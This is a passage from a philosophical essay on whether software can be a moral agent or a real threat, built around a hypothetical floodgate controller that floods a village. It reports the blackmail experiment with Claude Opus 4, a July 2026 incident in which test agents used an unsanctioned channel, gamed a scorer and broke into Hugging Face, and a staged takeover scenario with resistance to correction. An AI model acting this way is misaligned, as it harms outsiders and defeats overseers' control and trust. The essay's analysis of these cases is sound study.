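He compares computer viruses with biological viruses, which he doesn't consider alive because they can reproduce only inside an organism's cells. By his definition, an influenza virus isn't an agent, even though influenza kills hundreds of thousands of people a year.

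## Whether software can be a moral agent

Suppose a storm fills the reservoir. The trained controller keeps the gate nearly shut for hours, then opens it fully when the water nears the top of the dam. The surge floods a village and kills eleven people. An engineering firm developed the controller, a water company owns the dam, and the operator on duty could have used a switch to take over the gate.

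People who ask whether the controller is "responsible" may want to know whether it caused the flood, whether it is answerable for the flood, or whether anyone could wrong it, for example by erasing it. These questions can have different answers. Johnson, in *Computer systems* (2006), describes a landmine that kills a child years after a battle. The mine caused the death, but nobody can sensibly blame it or mistreat it. A ferry company may have to answer for a sinking, yet few people think the company suffers when a court fines it.

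The controller caused the flood in the sense that, with different weights, it would have opened the gate earlier and kept the village dry. Whether it is answerable for the flood depends on what answerability requires, which philosophers dispute.

### Three accounts that don't mention feelings

*On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (Floridi and Sanders, 2004) sets the least demanding conditions for moral agency. A moral agent must respond to its surroundings by changing its state (interactivity), be able to change its state without a stimulus (autonomy), and be able to change the rules by which its state changes (adaptability). Whether a system meets these conditions depends on the "level of abstraction", the set of features an observer chooses to track. The paper then defines morality as a threshold on those features. An agent is good if all its actions respect the threshold and evil if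 any of them violates it.

At the dam, the threshold might be a flow of 400 cubic metres a second past the village. The controller exceeded it, so it is evil if it is an agent at all. It seems to fail the adaptability requirement because its weights are fixed. If the firm had let it keep learning, an observer who tracks only the water and the gate would see its rule change from month to month. An observer who also tracks the weights would count them as part of its state, which changes by a training rule that stays the same. The same machine would then be a moral agent for the first observer but not for the second.

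Floridi and Sanders accept that agency depends on the level of description, and they use "evil" without implying blame. They require neither free will nor mental states, and they count animals and organisations as moral agents. Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, objects that calling something a moral agent already implies that people can properly praise or blame it. She seems right about the term's ordinary meaning. An engineer deciding which programs to take offline might still find the threshold useful, but she would learn from it only that a program had done more than a certain amount of harm.

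Johnson requires an intention. Drawing on the standard theory of action, she sets five conditions:

1. The agent has internal mental states, including an intention to act.
2. Something happens outwardly, such as a movement of the body.
3. The internal states cause the outward event.
4. The event has an effect.
5. The effect falls on someone whom it can help or harm.

Johnson thinks computers can meet every condition for moral agency except the first. The controller's internal states, for example, moved the gate, and the water reached people. To show what is missing, she imagines two men, John and Jack, who both believe Mary is about to do something terrible, want to stop her, and have a gun at hand. Only John forms the intention and shoots. Johnson attributes the difference to John's freedom, which she admits is "somewhat mysterious".

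In response to the objection that neural networks can be unpredictable too, Johnson argues that nobody can know whether their unpredictability resembles human freedom in the way that matters, because machines and humans are embodied so differently. This ignorance is a reason to doubt that computers can be moral agents by themselves, but it doesn't support her conclusion that they can *never* be.

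Johnson's positive account is more useful. She thinks artefacts are "moral entities" because designers deliberately make them ready to behave in certain ways, and users deliberately put them to work. Nobody designed a stick that falls on someone, or put it to work. Her harder case, published twenty years before an AI agent broke into Hugging Face, is a program that searches the internet for vulnerable computers, plants a worm in each and learns better ways of getting in. After a while, neither its designer nor its user knows exactly what it does. Johnson says her account still holds, since both took a risk by releasing it.

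List (2021), in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, argues that a corporation can have beliefs and goals of its own, which may differ from those of its members. He describes it as an AI system running on social hardware, as opposed to the electronic hardware of a robot or the biological hardware of a person. In his view, an entity of any of these kinds is fit to be held responsible for what it does if it can judge its options right or wrong and respond to that judgement, has the information it needs to judge them, and controls which option it takes.

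A company with a working ethics committee can meet these conditions. People can challenge it with reasons and demand a justification, which makes it what the philosopher Philip Pettit calls "conversable". List thinks an AI system could in principle do the same. The floodgate controller controls the gate and has some of the information, but it can't judge anything to be wrong.

One objection to comparing software with companies is that a company can weigh moral reasons only because the people in it can. List replies that it doesn't matter how an organisation does this, as long as the organisation as a whole responds to reasons. This reply is consistent, but it makes the precedent less helpful. Courts have centuries of experience with groups of people, but that is little evidence that something with no people in it could respond to moral reasons.

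### Whether a moral agent has to feel

According to Himma's *Artificial agency, consciousness, and the criteria for moral agency* (2009), a moral agent must be able to choose its acts freely and must know right from wrong. Knowing right from wrong includes having concepts such as "permissible", grasping basic principles, noticing which facts make a principle relevant and applying it correctly in clear cases. Himma argues that both requirements presuppose consciousness. He adds that praise and punishment are rational responses only to beings that can feel something like pride or shame.

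That last argument works better for punishment than for answerability in general. A fine can change how a ferry company behaves even though the company feels no shame. But its managers may feel shame, so the example of companies can't settle the question either way.

Véliz borrows a thought experiment from the philosophy of mind. A zombie, in this sense, is an imaginary being that is physically identical to a person and behaves exactly like one, but feels nothing. She argues that a zombie couldn't be a moral agent, and that algorithms are in the same position:

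1. A moral agent acts for moral reasons.
2. A fact is a reason for someone only if it matters to her.
3. Nothing matters to a being that can't feel pleasure or pain.
4. Algorithms can't feel pleasure or pain, so they are not moral agents.

Suppose a robot carries a woman's shopping when it detects that she is struggling. In Véliz's view, her aching arms cannot be a reason for the robot to help, because it doesn't want to spare her pain and doesn't know what that pain feels like; it only has an instruction. Véliz also gives the real example of some American for-profit colleges whose diplomas are worth little to employers. They have used algorithms to find customers by searching poor postal districts for people who click on advertisements for payday loans. The algorithms could not consider whether this was right or resign over it.

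Most of the argument depends on step 3. Véliz says that if you asked a zombie that had never felt pain to take its foot off yours, and it did, it would be unclear whether it was responding to your reason. But some people are born unable to feel physical pain. If one of them steps off your foot because she is hurting you, she is surely acting for the right reason. Véliz could answer that such a person knows grief and fear, and she does say that nobody needs to have felt every kind of pain to sympathise with it. Still, understanding a harm seems to depend less on having felt it than the foot example suggests.

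Psychopaths also complicate the argument. They feel pain and are often intelligent, but they lack guilt and sympathy, and Véliz doubts that they are full moral agents. She infers that sentience is necessary for moral agency but not sufficient. A critic could infer instead that moral agency depends on concern for other people, and then ask whether concern has to be a feeling.

Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, argues that a moral agent doesn't need feelings to act, have moral concepts, respond to moral reasons or understand morality. On Semler's view, the beliefs and desires behind an action needn't be felt. Kaitlyn believes that Switzerland is a country and takes her passport to Zurich, but believing this doesn't feel like anything. Thea can want a marker to write on a whiteboard without feeling a longing for it. Having moral concepts takes more than using moral words.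 It plausibly requires combining the concepts freely and telling a moral rule from a convention, but Semler thinks a being without experiences could do both.

Kaitlyn and Thea are conscious people, so even if they have a belief they don't feel, that doesn't show that a being with no experiences could have beliefs. Semler extends the argument to such beings by pointing out that the leading theories of belief refer to internal representations, patterns of behaviour or causal roles, none of which has to involve a feeling. How convincing this is depends on those theories. Semler doesn't claim that any existing AI system is a moral agent.

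None of these philosophers rules out silicon as such. Véliz comes closest, because she suspects that feeling may require a biological body, with a racing heart and goose bumps. If Lerchner is right that no program can be conscious, then Himma's and Véliz's conditions exclude all software, though not necessarily every artificial machine. Kagan and colleagues take a sensible middle position on substrate. They would describe two systems in the same terms if they process information in the same way, whatever they are made of, but they don't infer that both have the same moral standing.

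### Good conduct and moral reasons

Optimisation can help a system meet some of these conditions. A training procedure that keeps running makes a system adaptable, and training can teach a system to use information, control its surroundings and classify actions as right or wrong. List's example is a self-driving car that learns from thousands of traffic situations, each paired with the morally desirable response. Engineers could write moral rules into the car instead. Rules are easier to check in advance, but nobody has written down morality completely.

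No score measures the freedom Johnson has in mind, or sentience. Training could therefore produce them only as a by-product of something else.

It is also hard to tell whether a system that behaves well does so for moral reasons. Immanuel Kant described a shopkeeper who gives every customer the right change only because cheating would be bad for business. Suppose that after the flood the engineers train a new controller with a heavy penalty for each flooded house, and it keeps the houses dry. A human operator who lowers the gate because people are asleep downstream gets the same result. Véliz adopts the philosopher Nomy Arpaly's test, by which people deserve praise when their reasons for acting are the reasons that make the act right. Lowering the gate is right because people would otherwise drown, but the controller was penalized only for flooded houses.

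The difference could show at a campsite, where the operator would lower the gate to protect people in tents but the controller might flood them. Véliz expects this kind of failure whenever engineers use something measurable in place of what matters. For example, a program that avoided making people cry would never vaccinate a child. The engineers could add an exception for vaccinations and a penalty for flooding tents, but they would have to keep thinking of new cases.

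The campsite case removes the rewarded cue and leaves the moral reason in place. Researchers can also change something with no moral importance, such as the wording of a question. In 2025 the psychologists Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder gave several language models 22 dilemmas and compared their answers with those of 285 Americans. The models were more altruistic than the people when self-interest conflicted with the common good. But when the greater benefit required breaking a moral rule, they were more inclined than the people to do nothing.

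The researchers ran a second study, with 474 people, in which they varied whether "yes" meant acting or holding back. Most of the models tended to answer "no" either way, so reversing the question could reverse their advice. The people did not show this bias. Comparing models with and without the extra training that turns them into chatbots suggested that this training caused the bias.

Rewording a question doesn't change what happens to anyone, so something besides moral reasons affected the answers. That doesn't prove the models ignored moral reasons. People's moral judgements also depend on wording, though in other ways. The models are several generations old, so newer ones may do better.

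Another test is whether a system behaves differently when it thinks that nothing real is at stake. In an experiment that the AI company Anthropic published in 2025, its model Claude Opus 4 managed email at a fictional firm. The model learned from the messages that an executive was having an affair and was about to shut it down. It blackmailed him in 55.1 per cent of the runs where it wrote that the situation seemed real, compared with 6.5 per cent of the runs where it wrote that this was probably a test.

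A being that refrained from blackmail for the victim's sake should, if anything, refrain more often when it believes the victim is real, because a fictional executive can't suffer. The opposite happened, which looks more like the model behaving well because it thought it was being tested. This isn't conclusive, since the researchers sorted the runs by what the model wrote, and what a model writes about its own thinking may be wrong.

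Véliz wrote in 2021 that nobody can persuade an algorithm with good reasons, only program it. Chatbots can now change their answers when people argue with them, so by the behavioural standard this is no longer true. But they also give way to bad arguments, which is a reason to doubt that the good ones persuade them. A convincing candidate for moral agency would change its mind for good arguments but not bad ones, give the same advice however people phrased the question, protect people at risk, and behave as well in private as in a test. Researchers would also want evidence from inside the model that its representation of those people, and not some other cue, determined what it did.

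A system like that would largely meet List's conditions, but it would not satisfy Véliz. Behavioural experiments cannot settle their disagreement, because a zombie by definition passes every behavioural test that a person would pass.

### Who answers for the village

If the engineers had trained the controller only on spring floods, they would clearly be answerable for the deaths, because they should have anticipated a flood in October. Suppose instead that everyone was careful. The firm trained the controller on every flood on record, the water company paid for independent tests, and the operator followed a manual that told him not to interfere unless an alarm sounded. The storm was unlike any before it, and no alarm sounded.

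The table applies each account to this version. Some entries go beyond what the philosophers discuss.

| Account | Controller | Developer | Owner | Operator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Floridi and Sanders | Did evil, but without blame | Left open | Left open | Left open |
| Johnson | Part of the action, not answerable | Answerable for designing something risky | Answerable for using it | Answerable for his part in its use |
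| Himma | Not answerable unless conscious | Left open | Left open | Left open |
| Véliz | Not answerable, because it is a tool | Answerable | Answerable | Answerable as its supervisor |
| List | Not answerable, because it can't judge right and wrong | Only for its own part, unless it has accepted more | Only for its own part, unless it has accepted more | Only for what he did knowingly and willingly |

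According to List, people answer for a system's actions only through their roles in operating, authorising or designing it. The operator, owner and developer each did their part properly, so on his account there may be more harm than the humans can answer for. This is a *responsibility gap*, a problem the philosopher Andreas Matthias raised in 2004. Matthias argued that the makers and operators of learning machines can't, even in principle, predict what the machines will do. They therefore can't be responsible for it, and the machines can't either. He thought society had to either give up such machines, which he considered unrealistic, or live with the gap.

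List uses Johannes Himmelreich's more exact definition, under which a responsibility gap exists when something that can act only in a minimal sense does something, nobody else is fully responsible for it, and a human who did the same would have been responsible. The careful version of the flood seems to fit, because a human operator who held the gate down for hours and then drowned a village would probably be responsible.

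Matthias infers too much from unpredictability. The engineers couldn't have foreseen this flood, but they could foresee that a trained controller would sometimes go wrong. Someone who lets a dog loose among sheep is to blame when it bites one, even if they couldn't predict which. List agrees that unpredictability alone doesn't excuse people, and Johnson in effect does too. *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* (2008), a reply to Floridi and Sanders, asks whether an agent that rewrites its own program could become so autonomous that its designer is no longer responsible. Even if it could, somebody would have had to decide to let such a program run a dam.

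Véliz denies that there is a gap. She holds that people are fully responsible for the tools they create and use, and she fears that blaming algorithms would excuse those people and encourage recklessness. Her fear is reasonable, but it doesn't show that somebody is always to blame. A surgeon can do everything right with a good scalpel and still lose the patient. Véliz needs to explain what the engineers should have done differently, or accept that people can be fully responsible for deaths that no reasonable care would have prevented.

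One response is to avoid using the machine. List quotes Robert Sparrow, who argues that nobody can punish an autonomous weapon, and that blaming the officer who ordered its use would sometimes mean blaming him for what he couldn't control. Sparrow concludes that using such weapons is unfair either to the casualties or to the officer.

List's own proposal would allow autonomous systems in high-stakes settings only if they are fit to answer for themselves, or if someone has accepted liability for them. He wants to prevent companies from escaping the consequences of a risky decision by blaming the algorithm. He is thinking of cases like the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that sank in 1987, killing almost two hundred people. An inquiry found sloppiness throughout the company, but the legal focus was on individual guilt, and nobody was held adequately responsible. List would have held the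 company itself responsible.

*Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, a reply to List, criticizes both parts of his proposal. Requiring AI to be moral could keep a system that diagnoses illness better than doctors off the market for years, even though regulators could check its performance and withdraw it if it were dangerous. Strict liability, which makes someone pay whether or not they were at fault, would place the cost on people who by assumption did nothing wrong. The reply also denies that anyone is related to an AI system the way members are related to their company, so there is no obvious person to hold liable. It suggests no-fault insurance for medical AI, which would compensate injured people without blaming anyone.

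The objection to strict liability is stronger for hospitals than for the dam. The water company chose to automate the gate and keeps the savings, so it seems fair to make the company pay when the gate drowns people, even if the company was careful. European product law already makes manufacturers pay for defective software without proof of carelessness. Insurance would compensate the villagers just as well, but it would give the company less reason to be careful unless the premium depended on its safety record.

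Either arrangement would pay the survivors, and an investigation could help to prevent the next flood. In the careful version, there may still be nobody to blame, even if the survivors might want someone to blame. List finds this more troubling than having nobody to blame for a natural disaster, because an agent caused the harm. But the controller is an agent only in a minimal sense, and if it can't understand what it did, its part in the deaths seems more like an avalanche's than a murderer's.

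### Erasing the controller

Suppose the water company deletes the controller's weights and announces that it has dealt with the culprit. Véliz would call this theatre. She says the same of locking a robot in a cell, because taking away freedom can't punish something that doesn't value it. She also thinks that people don't need an algorithm's permission to modify or terminate it, since it doesn't care whether it exists. If she is right that the controller feels nothing, deleting it doesn't wrong it.

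Being answerable for its actions wouldn't by itself give software a moral claim on our concern. List separates such a claim from legal rights. Companies can own property and make contracts because they couldn't do their work otherwise, not because anyone is concerned about their feelings. In 2017 a European Parliament report recommended exploring a status of "electronic persons" for the most sophisticated robots, which would make them responsible for repairing any damage they caused. Victims could then sue the robot, but the proposal doesn't assume that it can suffer. List thinks an AI system might have a stronger moral status if it were conscious, but in 2021 he called that possibility very hypothetical. A conscious system might have a claim on our concern without being answerable for its actions, as a dog does.

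A better reason not to delete the weights is that investigators will need them, along with a record of what the sensors and the controller were doing, to find out why the gate stayed down for so long. List supports a proposal by Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka to fit autonomous systems with an "ethical black box", similar to an aircraft's flight recorder, for this purpose. The company would be wronging the villagers if it deleted the weights the morning after the flood.

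## Whether a threat requires an agent

Few critics defend step 1 of the sceptical argument, that a threat must come from something physical that acts for itself. John Searle (2014) came closest in *What Your Computer Can't Know*, his review of *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom's book about the danger of machines far more intelligent than people. Searle concluded that such machines would pose no danger by themselves, because they would have no motives.

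### Searle against Bostrom

The conclusion depends on the Chinese room, a thought experiment that Searle published in 1980. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rule book in his own language. People outside pass him questions in Chinese. He matches the characters by shape, copies out the ones the rules prescribe and passes them back. The people outside think they are corresponding with a Chinese speaker, but the man hasn't understood a word. Searle argued that a computer does only what this man does, so running a program can't be enough for understanding. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, his target was functionalism, the view that a belief or desire is defined by its causal role and not by the material that plays it.

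In the 2014 review the argument goes roughly like this:

1. A computer only manipulates symbols, and the Chinese room shows that this can't give it beliefs or desires.
2. Without beliefs and desires, it has no motivation.
3. Bostrom's readers are worried about a superintelligence that is maliciously motivated.
4. Such a machine would be a danger only if its malice were real, and malice can't be real without consciousness.
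5. So the prospect of computers "rising up and killing us, all by themselves" is not a real danger.

Many philosophers reject step 1, often arguing that the man is only one part of a system that might understand Chinese as a whole. The replies below are mostly objections to steps 3 and 4 that assume step 1 for the sake of argument.

Searle found it easy to imagine robots that a conscious mind had programmed to kill every human they recognised. According to Levine's summary in *John Searle explains why computers will not become our overlords*, Searle thought computers endanger us only when people misuse them, as people can misuse fire or nuclear reactions. The comparison gives this view little support, because fires and reactors also harm people when nobody deliberately misuses them. The Chernobyl reactor, for example, exploded in 1986 during a safety test.

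### Danger without malice

Within weeks, the computer scientist Bill Hibbard objected to step 4 in *Comment on John Searle's "What Your Computer Can’t Know"* (2014). He wrote that the danger of AI "is in its behavior", whether or not the machine is conscious. Searle had said that nobody cares whether a computer driving a car is conscious. Hibbard pointed out that such a car can still run people over, which is why Google put so much effort into making its cars safe.

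The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI, objected to step 3. Its *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* points out that Bostrom's definition of superintelligence leaves open whether the machine is conscious. In a footnote, Bostrom also leaves open whether it has what Searle would call true intentionality, meaning thoughts that are really about something. He was worried about a machine that makes very good plans for a badly chosen goal.

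MIRI quotes a warning from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. If a system's objective depends on only some of the variables it controls, the system will often push the others to extreme values, because the objective doesn't penalize doing so.

Suppose the program that plans the dam's releases must let 2.4 million cubic metres of water a day through the turbines, and its score counts only the income from electricity. A unit of electricity sells for £50 in 23 of the 24 hours and for £51 in the other. Spreading the water evenly would send about 28 cubic metres a second down the river. But the program scores highest by releasing it all in the £51 hour, if the turbines can take it. This raises income by about 2 per cent and sends 667 cubic metres a second past the village. This requires no hostility toward the villagers. The plan endangers them for a small gain because the score leaves out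 their safety.

Russell adds that a sufficiently capable system will prefer to keep running and to acquire resources, because both help it complete its task. The example of the dam is not enough evidence for this claim, which is about planners in general.

In *Does the ‘Chinese room’ argument preclude a robot uprising?*, the mathematician Olle Häggström accepts the Chinese room for the sake of argument but still rejects Searle's conclusion. He notes that Searle had allowed that a program might duplicate the complete outward behaviour of a human brain. Such a program would contain structures that function as desires, even if they weren't real desires. Häggström calls them "z-desires", after the philosophers' zombies. For example, a chess program that tunes itself by playing against itself may come to place a high value on having both rooks on a certain file, though nobody told it to. It has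 only a z-desire to put them there, but it still moves them there. Häggström asks why a superintelligent machine couldn't similarly form a z-desire to wipe out humanity, if humanity stood between it and its goal.

In Häggström's example, the person playing against the program will lose whether or not the program has real desires. The example would therefore still hold if Searle answered that a z-desire is only something people read into the program, as he thought they could read a word processor into a wall.

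A narrower defence is that Searle was talking only about malicious machines. He may be right about those, but that rules out only the scenario from films in which a computer comes to hate people, and Bostrom's book doesn't depend on that scenario.

Searle's side would do better to argue that a machine needs consciousness to plan well enough to be very dangerous. MIRI admits that nobody understands consciousness well enough to rule this out. But the Chinese room can't support the argument, because it assumes competence. *AI prediction case study 3* explains that the man in the room produces the same outputs as the program. Anyone who makes this argument therefore needs evidence about what unconscious machines can't do, and has to revise the argument whenever a machine does one of those things.

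Searle also distinguished a computer model of a heart from an artificial heart, which really pumps blood. By his standard, the floodgate controller is like the artificial heart, because it really opens a gate. Ned O'Gorman, who discusses Searle's heart example in The Hedgehog Review (2014), accepts that computers have no psychology. But he thinks that people already behave as though computers believe and desire things, and that this is more dangerous than any future machine mind.

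### Rao's ghosts

In *Beyond Hyperanthropomorphism*, the writer Venkatesh Rao accepts that AI can do a good deal of damage. He lists drones that kill efficiently, trading algorithms that lose billions and faulty updates that disable whole fleets of cars, and regards these as ordinary engineering risks. He objects to the "special" fear of AI, which he thinks comes from imagining "super" versions of human traits such as intelligence and intention.

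Rao holds that this fear makes sense only if the machine has subjective experience, or in the philosopher Thomas Nagel's phrase, if there is something it is like to be the machine, and if that experience exceeds ours in some way. He argues that people who fear superintelligence skip the first condition. They take a measurable skill, such as looking many moves ahead, extrapolate it and name the result as if it belonged to somebody. By that standard, he jokes, a printed bus timetable is cleverer than anyone who can't memorise it, because it "thinks" a thousand moves ahead.

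He allows that AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, may have experiences, and he thinks robots with bodies are the most promising route to more machine experience. But he denies that there is any in language models like GPT-3, whose training text seems to him a junk-heap rather than a coherent world that anyone could experience.

The timetable example is a good reason not to infer general intelligence from one number. But it also shows that Rao's test leaves out whether a system responds to changing conditions. When the river floods the road, a planning program connected to traffic reports reroutes the bus, while the timetable stays the same. An observer can see that difference without knowing whether either of them experiences anything.

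Rao says a thermostat has a simple kind of intention that makes perfect sense. He doesn't explain why a more capable system should need subjective experience before its intentions cause new kinds of trouble. The risk of burglary is harder to manage in one respect than the risk of a bridge collapse, because burglars look for weaknesses in the precautions against them. If AI risk is special, an AI system's ability to look for such weaknesses may be a better reason than any inner life.

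### From output to injury

Luciano Floridi, whose book Searle reviewed together with Bostrom's, agreed with Searle that digital systems can't think. But in a letter to The New York Review of Books, Floridi wrote that the pressing problem is what "our environments are gradually enabling them to achieve". People have rebuilt much of the world so that machines can operate in it without understanding it.

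Machinery is the most direct way for a program's output to hurt somebody. The floodgate controller needs only a wire to a motor.

Software can also act through money. In 2012 defective code in the trading algorithms of the American firm Knight Capital made millions of trades in 45 minutes and lost the firm $440 million before tax. MIRI uses this case to show that a program can do great harm very efficiently when it does something its programmers didn't intend. Money can also buy equipment and pay people. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, suggest that a superintelligent system could earn money by trading.

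A program can also act through people. Suppose it imitates the chief engineer's voice on the telephone and tells the operator to open the gate. If he opens it and causes a flood, the call is also a cause, because without it he would have left the gate shut. Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, think it extremely unlikely that a rogue AI will wipe out humanity. To counter manipulation, they recommend the defences that companies already use against fraudulent emails, such as training staff and installing detection software. Those defences would make sense even if no program ever has an intention.

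Stuxnet shows that a program can destroy physical objects. Security researchers discovered this malicious program in 2010, after it had spread to about 100,000 computers. It did little to most of them, because its builders had aimed it at the equipment that controlled uranium centrifuges at Natanz in Iran. It drove them at damaging speeds while the operators' screens showed normal readings. The Institute for Science and International Security, a research group in Washington, estimated that it may have destroyed about 1,000 of the plant's roughly 9,000 centrifuges. Most analysts believe that the United States and Israel built it, though neither has officially said so.

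Stuxnet couldn't learn. It was a "physically real threat" in two of the three senses, because the harm was physical and the program made the difference, but not in the third, because its aim came entirely from its builders. They couldn't count on guiding it once it was inside the plant, which kept its control systems off the internet. So it carried out their plan without supervision, although hardly anyone would say that it acted for itself.

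The political scientist Thomas Rid has given the best argument that code isn't violent in itself. In *Cyber War Will Not Take Place*, a 2012 article he later expanded into a book, he follows the military theorist Carl von Clausewitz, who held that an act of war must be violent, serve as a means to an end and have a political purpose. Rid argues that no cyber attack so far has met all three conditions, and he classes Stuxnet as sabotage. Code carries no explosive charge, so it can hurt people only indirectly, by releasing energy already present in the machine it attacks.

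John Stone, a scholar of war at King's College London, replied to Rid in *Cyber War Will Take Place!* (2013). He separates force, violence and killing, which he thinks Rid conflates. He argues that war requires force, but an act of war doesn't have to kill anyone, and breaking things can be enough. Stuxnet could therefore count as an act of war.

Rid is right that the plant's own electricity supplied the energy that broke the centrifuges. Similarly, when a saboteur removes the bolts from a railway line, the train supplies the energy for the crash. A court might agree that his act wasn't violent, but it would still send him to prison. Whether such acts count as violence matters to governments deciding whether they may respond with bombs. It doesn't affect whether code can be dangerous, because Rid and Stone agree that Stuxnet wrecked machinery.

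### What happened in July 2026

Stuxnet's builders chose both its target and its method. In the attack on Hugging Face, people supplied a task and the agents found the target. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, report what they learned about the attack from a total of six days at OpenAI. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which tests what AI systems can do, and Greenblatt is from Redwood Research, which works on AI safety.

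The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. According to a summary by Greenblatt (2026), about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another used an unsanctioned message board between 7 and 13 July. Within four hours they had developed a cheat that worked throughout the test. They then spent days trying to get the program that scores the test to accept their cheats. noze, a software company, reports in its summary, *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, that the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and that 700 agents took part in the attack.

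The case is clear on causation, since Hugging Face, a company that had nothing to do with the test, suffered a break-in. Its engineers had to work on their computers in response, so "only lines of code" is wrong if it means that nothing really happened.

The agents' aims are harder to establish. According to noze, METR concluded that the motive was to understand how the scorer worked. If so, the agents broke into Hugging Face's systems because this seemed useful for getting a better score, not out of hostility to the company. That is much closer to what Bostrom and Russell describe than to the malice Searle was discussing. It also fits the sceptics' point that people had set the goal, though Hobbhahn says nobody intended the break-in.

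The evidence for this motive has gaps. It relies partly on what the agents wrote, and noze reports that 7 per cent of the transcripts the investigators examined were spoofed. OpenAI also redacted some of the report, though the investigators say they marked every redaction that was important to their conclusions. In a LessWrong thread about the report, a reader criticises OpenAI's very restrictive terms and asks for the kind of access that American investigators get after a plane crash.

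The account of the agents' motive is still an informed reconstruction, and METR itself wants further investigation. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports METR's view that outsiders would need to run the models themselves, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar episodes. They could also remove parts of the training data and see whether the behaviour disappears. Such experiments might show whether the agents had a general habit of gaming scores or had worked out this plan for this test.

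The agents also didn't all behave alike. The LessWrong thread quotes one that described another agent's activity as malicious and took no part. This counts against describing the swarm as one creature with one purpose. What the refusal shows about that agent is less clear, since training can produce a refusal as well as an attack.

Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) calls the incident a warning shot. One of the investigators agrees in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* and adds that it might be the last one we get. The attack alone can't support that forecast, but it does show that agents can do real harm to outsiders while pursuing an ordinary goal, and that they can do it together.

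### Cronin's anti-gravity

Lee Cronin thinks that people who predict an AI catastrophe have not first explained how it would happen. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, he said that scientists can estimate the chance of an asteroid hitting the Earth because asteroids have hit it before and the mechanism is known, but that nobody can do this for artificial general intelligence. He compared it to worrying that somebody will discover anti-gravity and the atmosphere will float away. He said that no one can give the probability of that either, because it has no mechanism, and that no one worries about it. When he asks for the mechanism of AI doom, he says, people "just make something up".

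Proponents do offer a mechanism. As Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct it, it has roughly five stages:

1. People can't specify exactly what they want an AI system to do.
2. Whatever its goal, a capable system will find it useful to keep running and to gain resources.
3. AI systems improve themselves until they are far more intelligent than people.
4. People notice that the system isn't doing what they intended and try to correct it, and it resists.
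5. It anticipates their efforts, and they can't regain control.

The evidence for these stages is very uneven. Researchers have repeatedly seen the first, in games and elsewhere. The July attack is an example of something like the second, since the agents gained access to other people's computers as a means to a score, but one incident doesn't show that capable systems do this whatever their goal. The third is a disputed forecast. The evidence for the fourth comes from experiments such as Anthropic's blackmail test, and the fifth has never happened.

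Cronin is therefore wrong that there is no mechanism, but right that nobody can calculate a probability from it as astronomers can for asteroids. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) says that there is no standard method for estimating "P(doom)", the probability of an AI catastrophe, and that each estimate is one person's judgement. Small disagreements about each stage also compound. If each of the five stages has a 90 per cent chance of happening given the ones before it, the chance that all five happen is 59 per cent. At 50 per cent a stage, it falls to 3 per cent, and at 20 per cent, to about 1 in 3,000.

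But Cronin goes beyond calling the probability of doom unknown and puts it at zero. If a probability requires a mechanism, he can't justify zero without showing that every possible mechanism fails.

Anti-gravity is a poor comparison for the same reason. People can ignore it because a well-tested theory of gravity rules it out and no company is spending billions to build it. A better comparison might be nuclear energy in 1933, when the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting power from atoms as "moonshine". He knew of no mechanism that would work. By the usual account, Leo Szilard thought of the chain reaction soon after reading a report of Rutherford's speech. The example shows that not knowing a mechanism is weak evidence that there isn't one. It doesn't show that AI doom will happen, since many ideas dismissed as moonshine never worked.

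*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) argues that catastrophic risk doesn't require consciousness or hostility, but that each step needs its own evidence, from the first failure to its spread, the failure of safeguards and the loss of any chance of recovery. This standard is more useful than giving a single probability or none. People live all over the world in very different circumstances, so even an unprecedented disaster might leave survivors. Stuxnet and the July attack are evidence that software can do serious harm, but not evidence for most of the steps from there to extinction. Extinction is therefore unproven, but this doesn't mean that AI is no threat.

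### Physical limits and checkpoints

Even a very clever program needs electricity, chips and people to repair them. Richards and colleagues build their case on this dependence. They say that one species causes the extinction of another by competing for resources, by hunting it or by changing its environment, and that none of these applies to AI at present. They write that AI "cannot physically hunt us", and people supply everything it runs on. A superintelligent system would presumably preserve humans because it would see that it needs them as humans need plants. It could do without humans only in a fully automated economy, where mines, shipping and chip factories run themselves. Building such an economy would take a long time, and people could stop at each major step.

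This is a good argument against sudden extinction. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which catalogues the arguments in the debate over AI risk, records similar claims that physical and network limits would keep an AI system from spreading quickly around the world. But a system's dependence on people restrains it only if it thinks about its own future. Stuxnet depended on Iranian electricity and still damaged Iranian centrifuges. Critics therefore can't easily combine this argument with the claim that software has no aims, because a program without aims has no reason to spare the people who maintain it.

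Cronin also argues on the podcast that nobody could engineer a virus that kills all humans, because a virus that is too deadly kills everyone nearby and then dies out. But a virus has this problem only if it kills its hosts before they can infect others. A person with HIV can infect others for years before becoming ill. A program that has already copied itself elsewhere doesn't have this problem, because its copies survive when the machine it damaged stops working.

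He also says that a machine couldn't turn the world into paperclips, Bostrom's example, because there isn't enough energy or material. That may be right, but it only sets a very high upper limit on the harm. *AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* (Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, 2023) argues that a system doesn't need unlimited abilities to be dangerous, and that even a narrow system can be destructive.

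Swoboda and colleagues examine the checkpoints one at a time and doubt that any would work once a superintelligent system existed. It could earn money, persuade people, break into weapons systems and store copies of itself in case somebody turned it off. This follows fairly easily from their definition of superintelligence, which includes being far better than people at planning and persuasion. But the definition can't show that anyone will build such a system, or that persuasion could make up for not having a chip factory.

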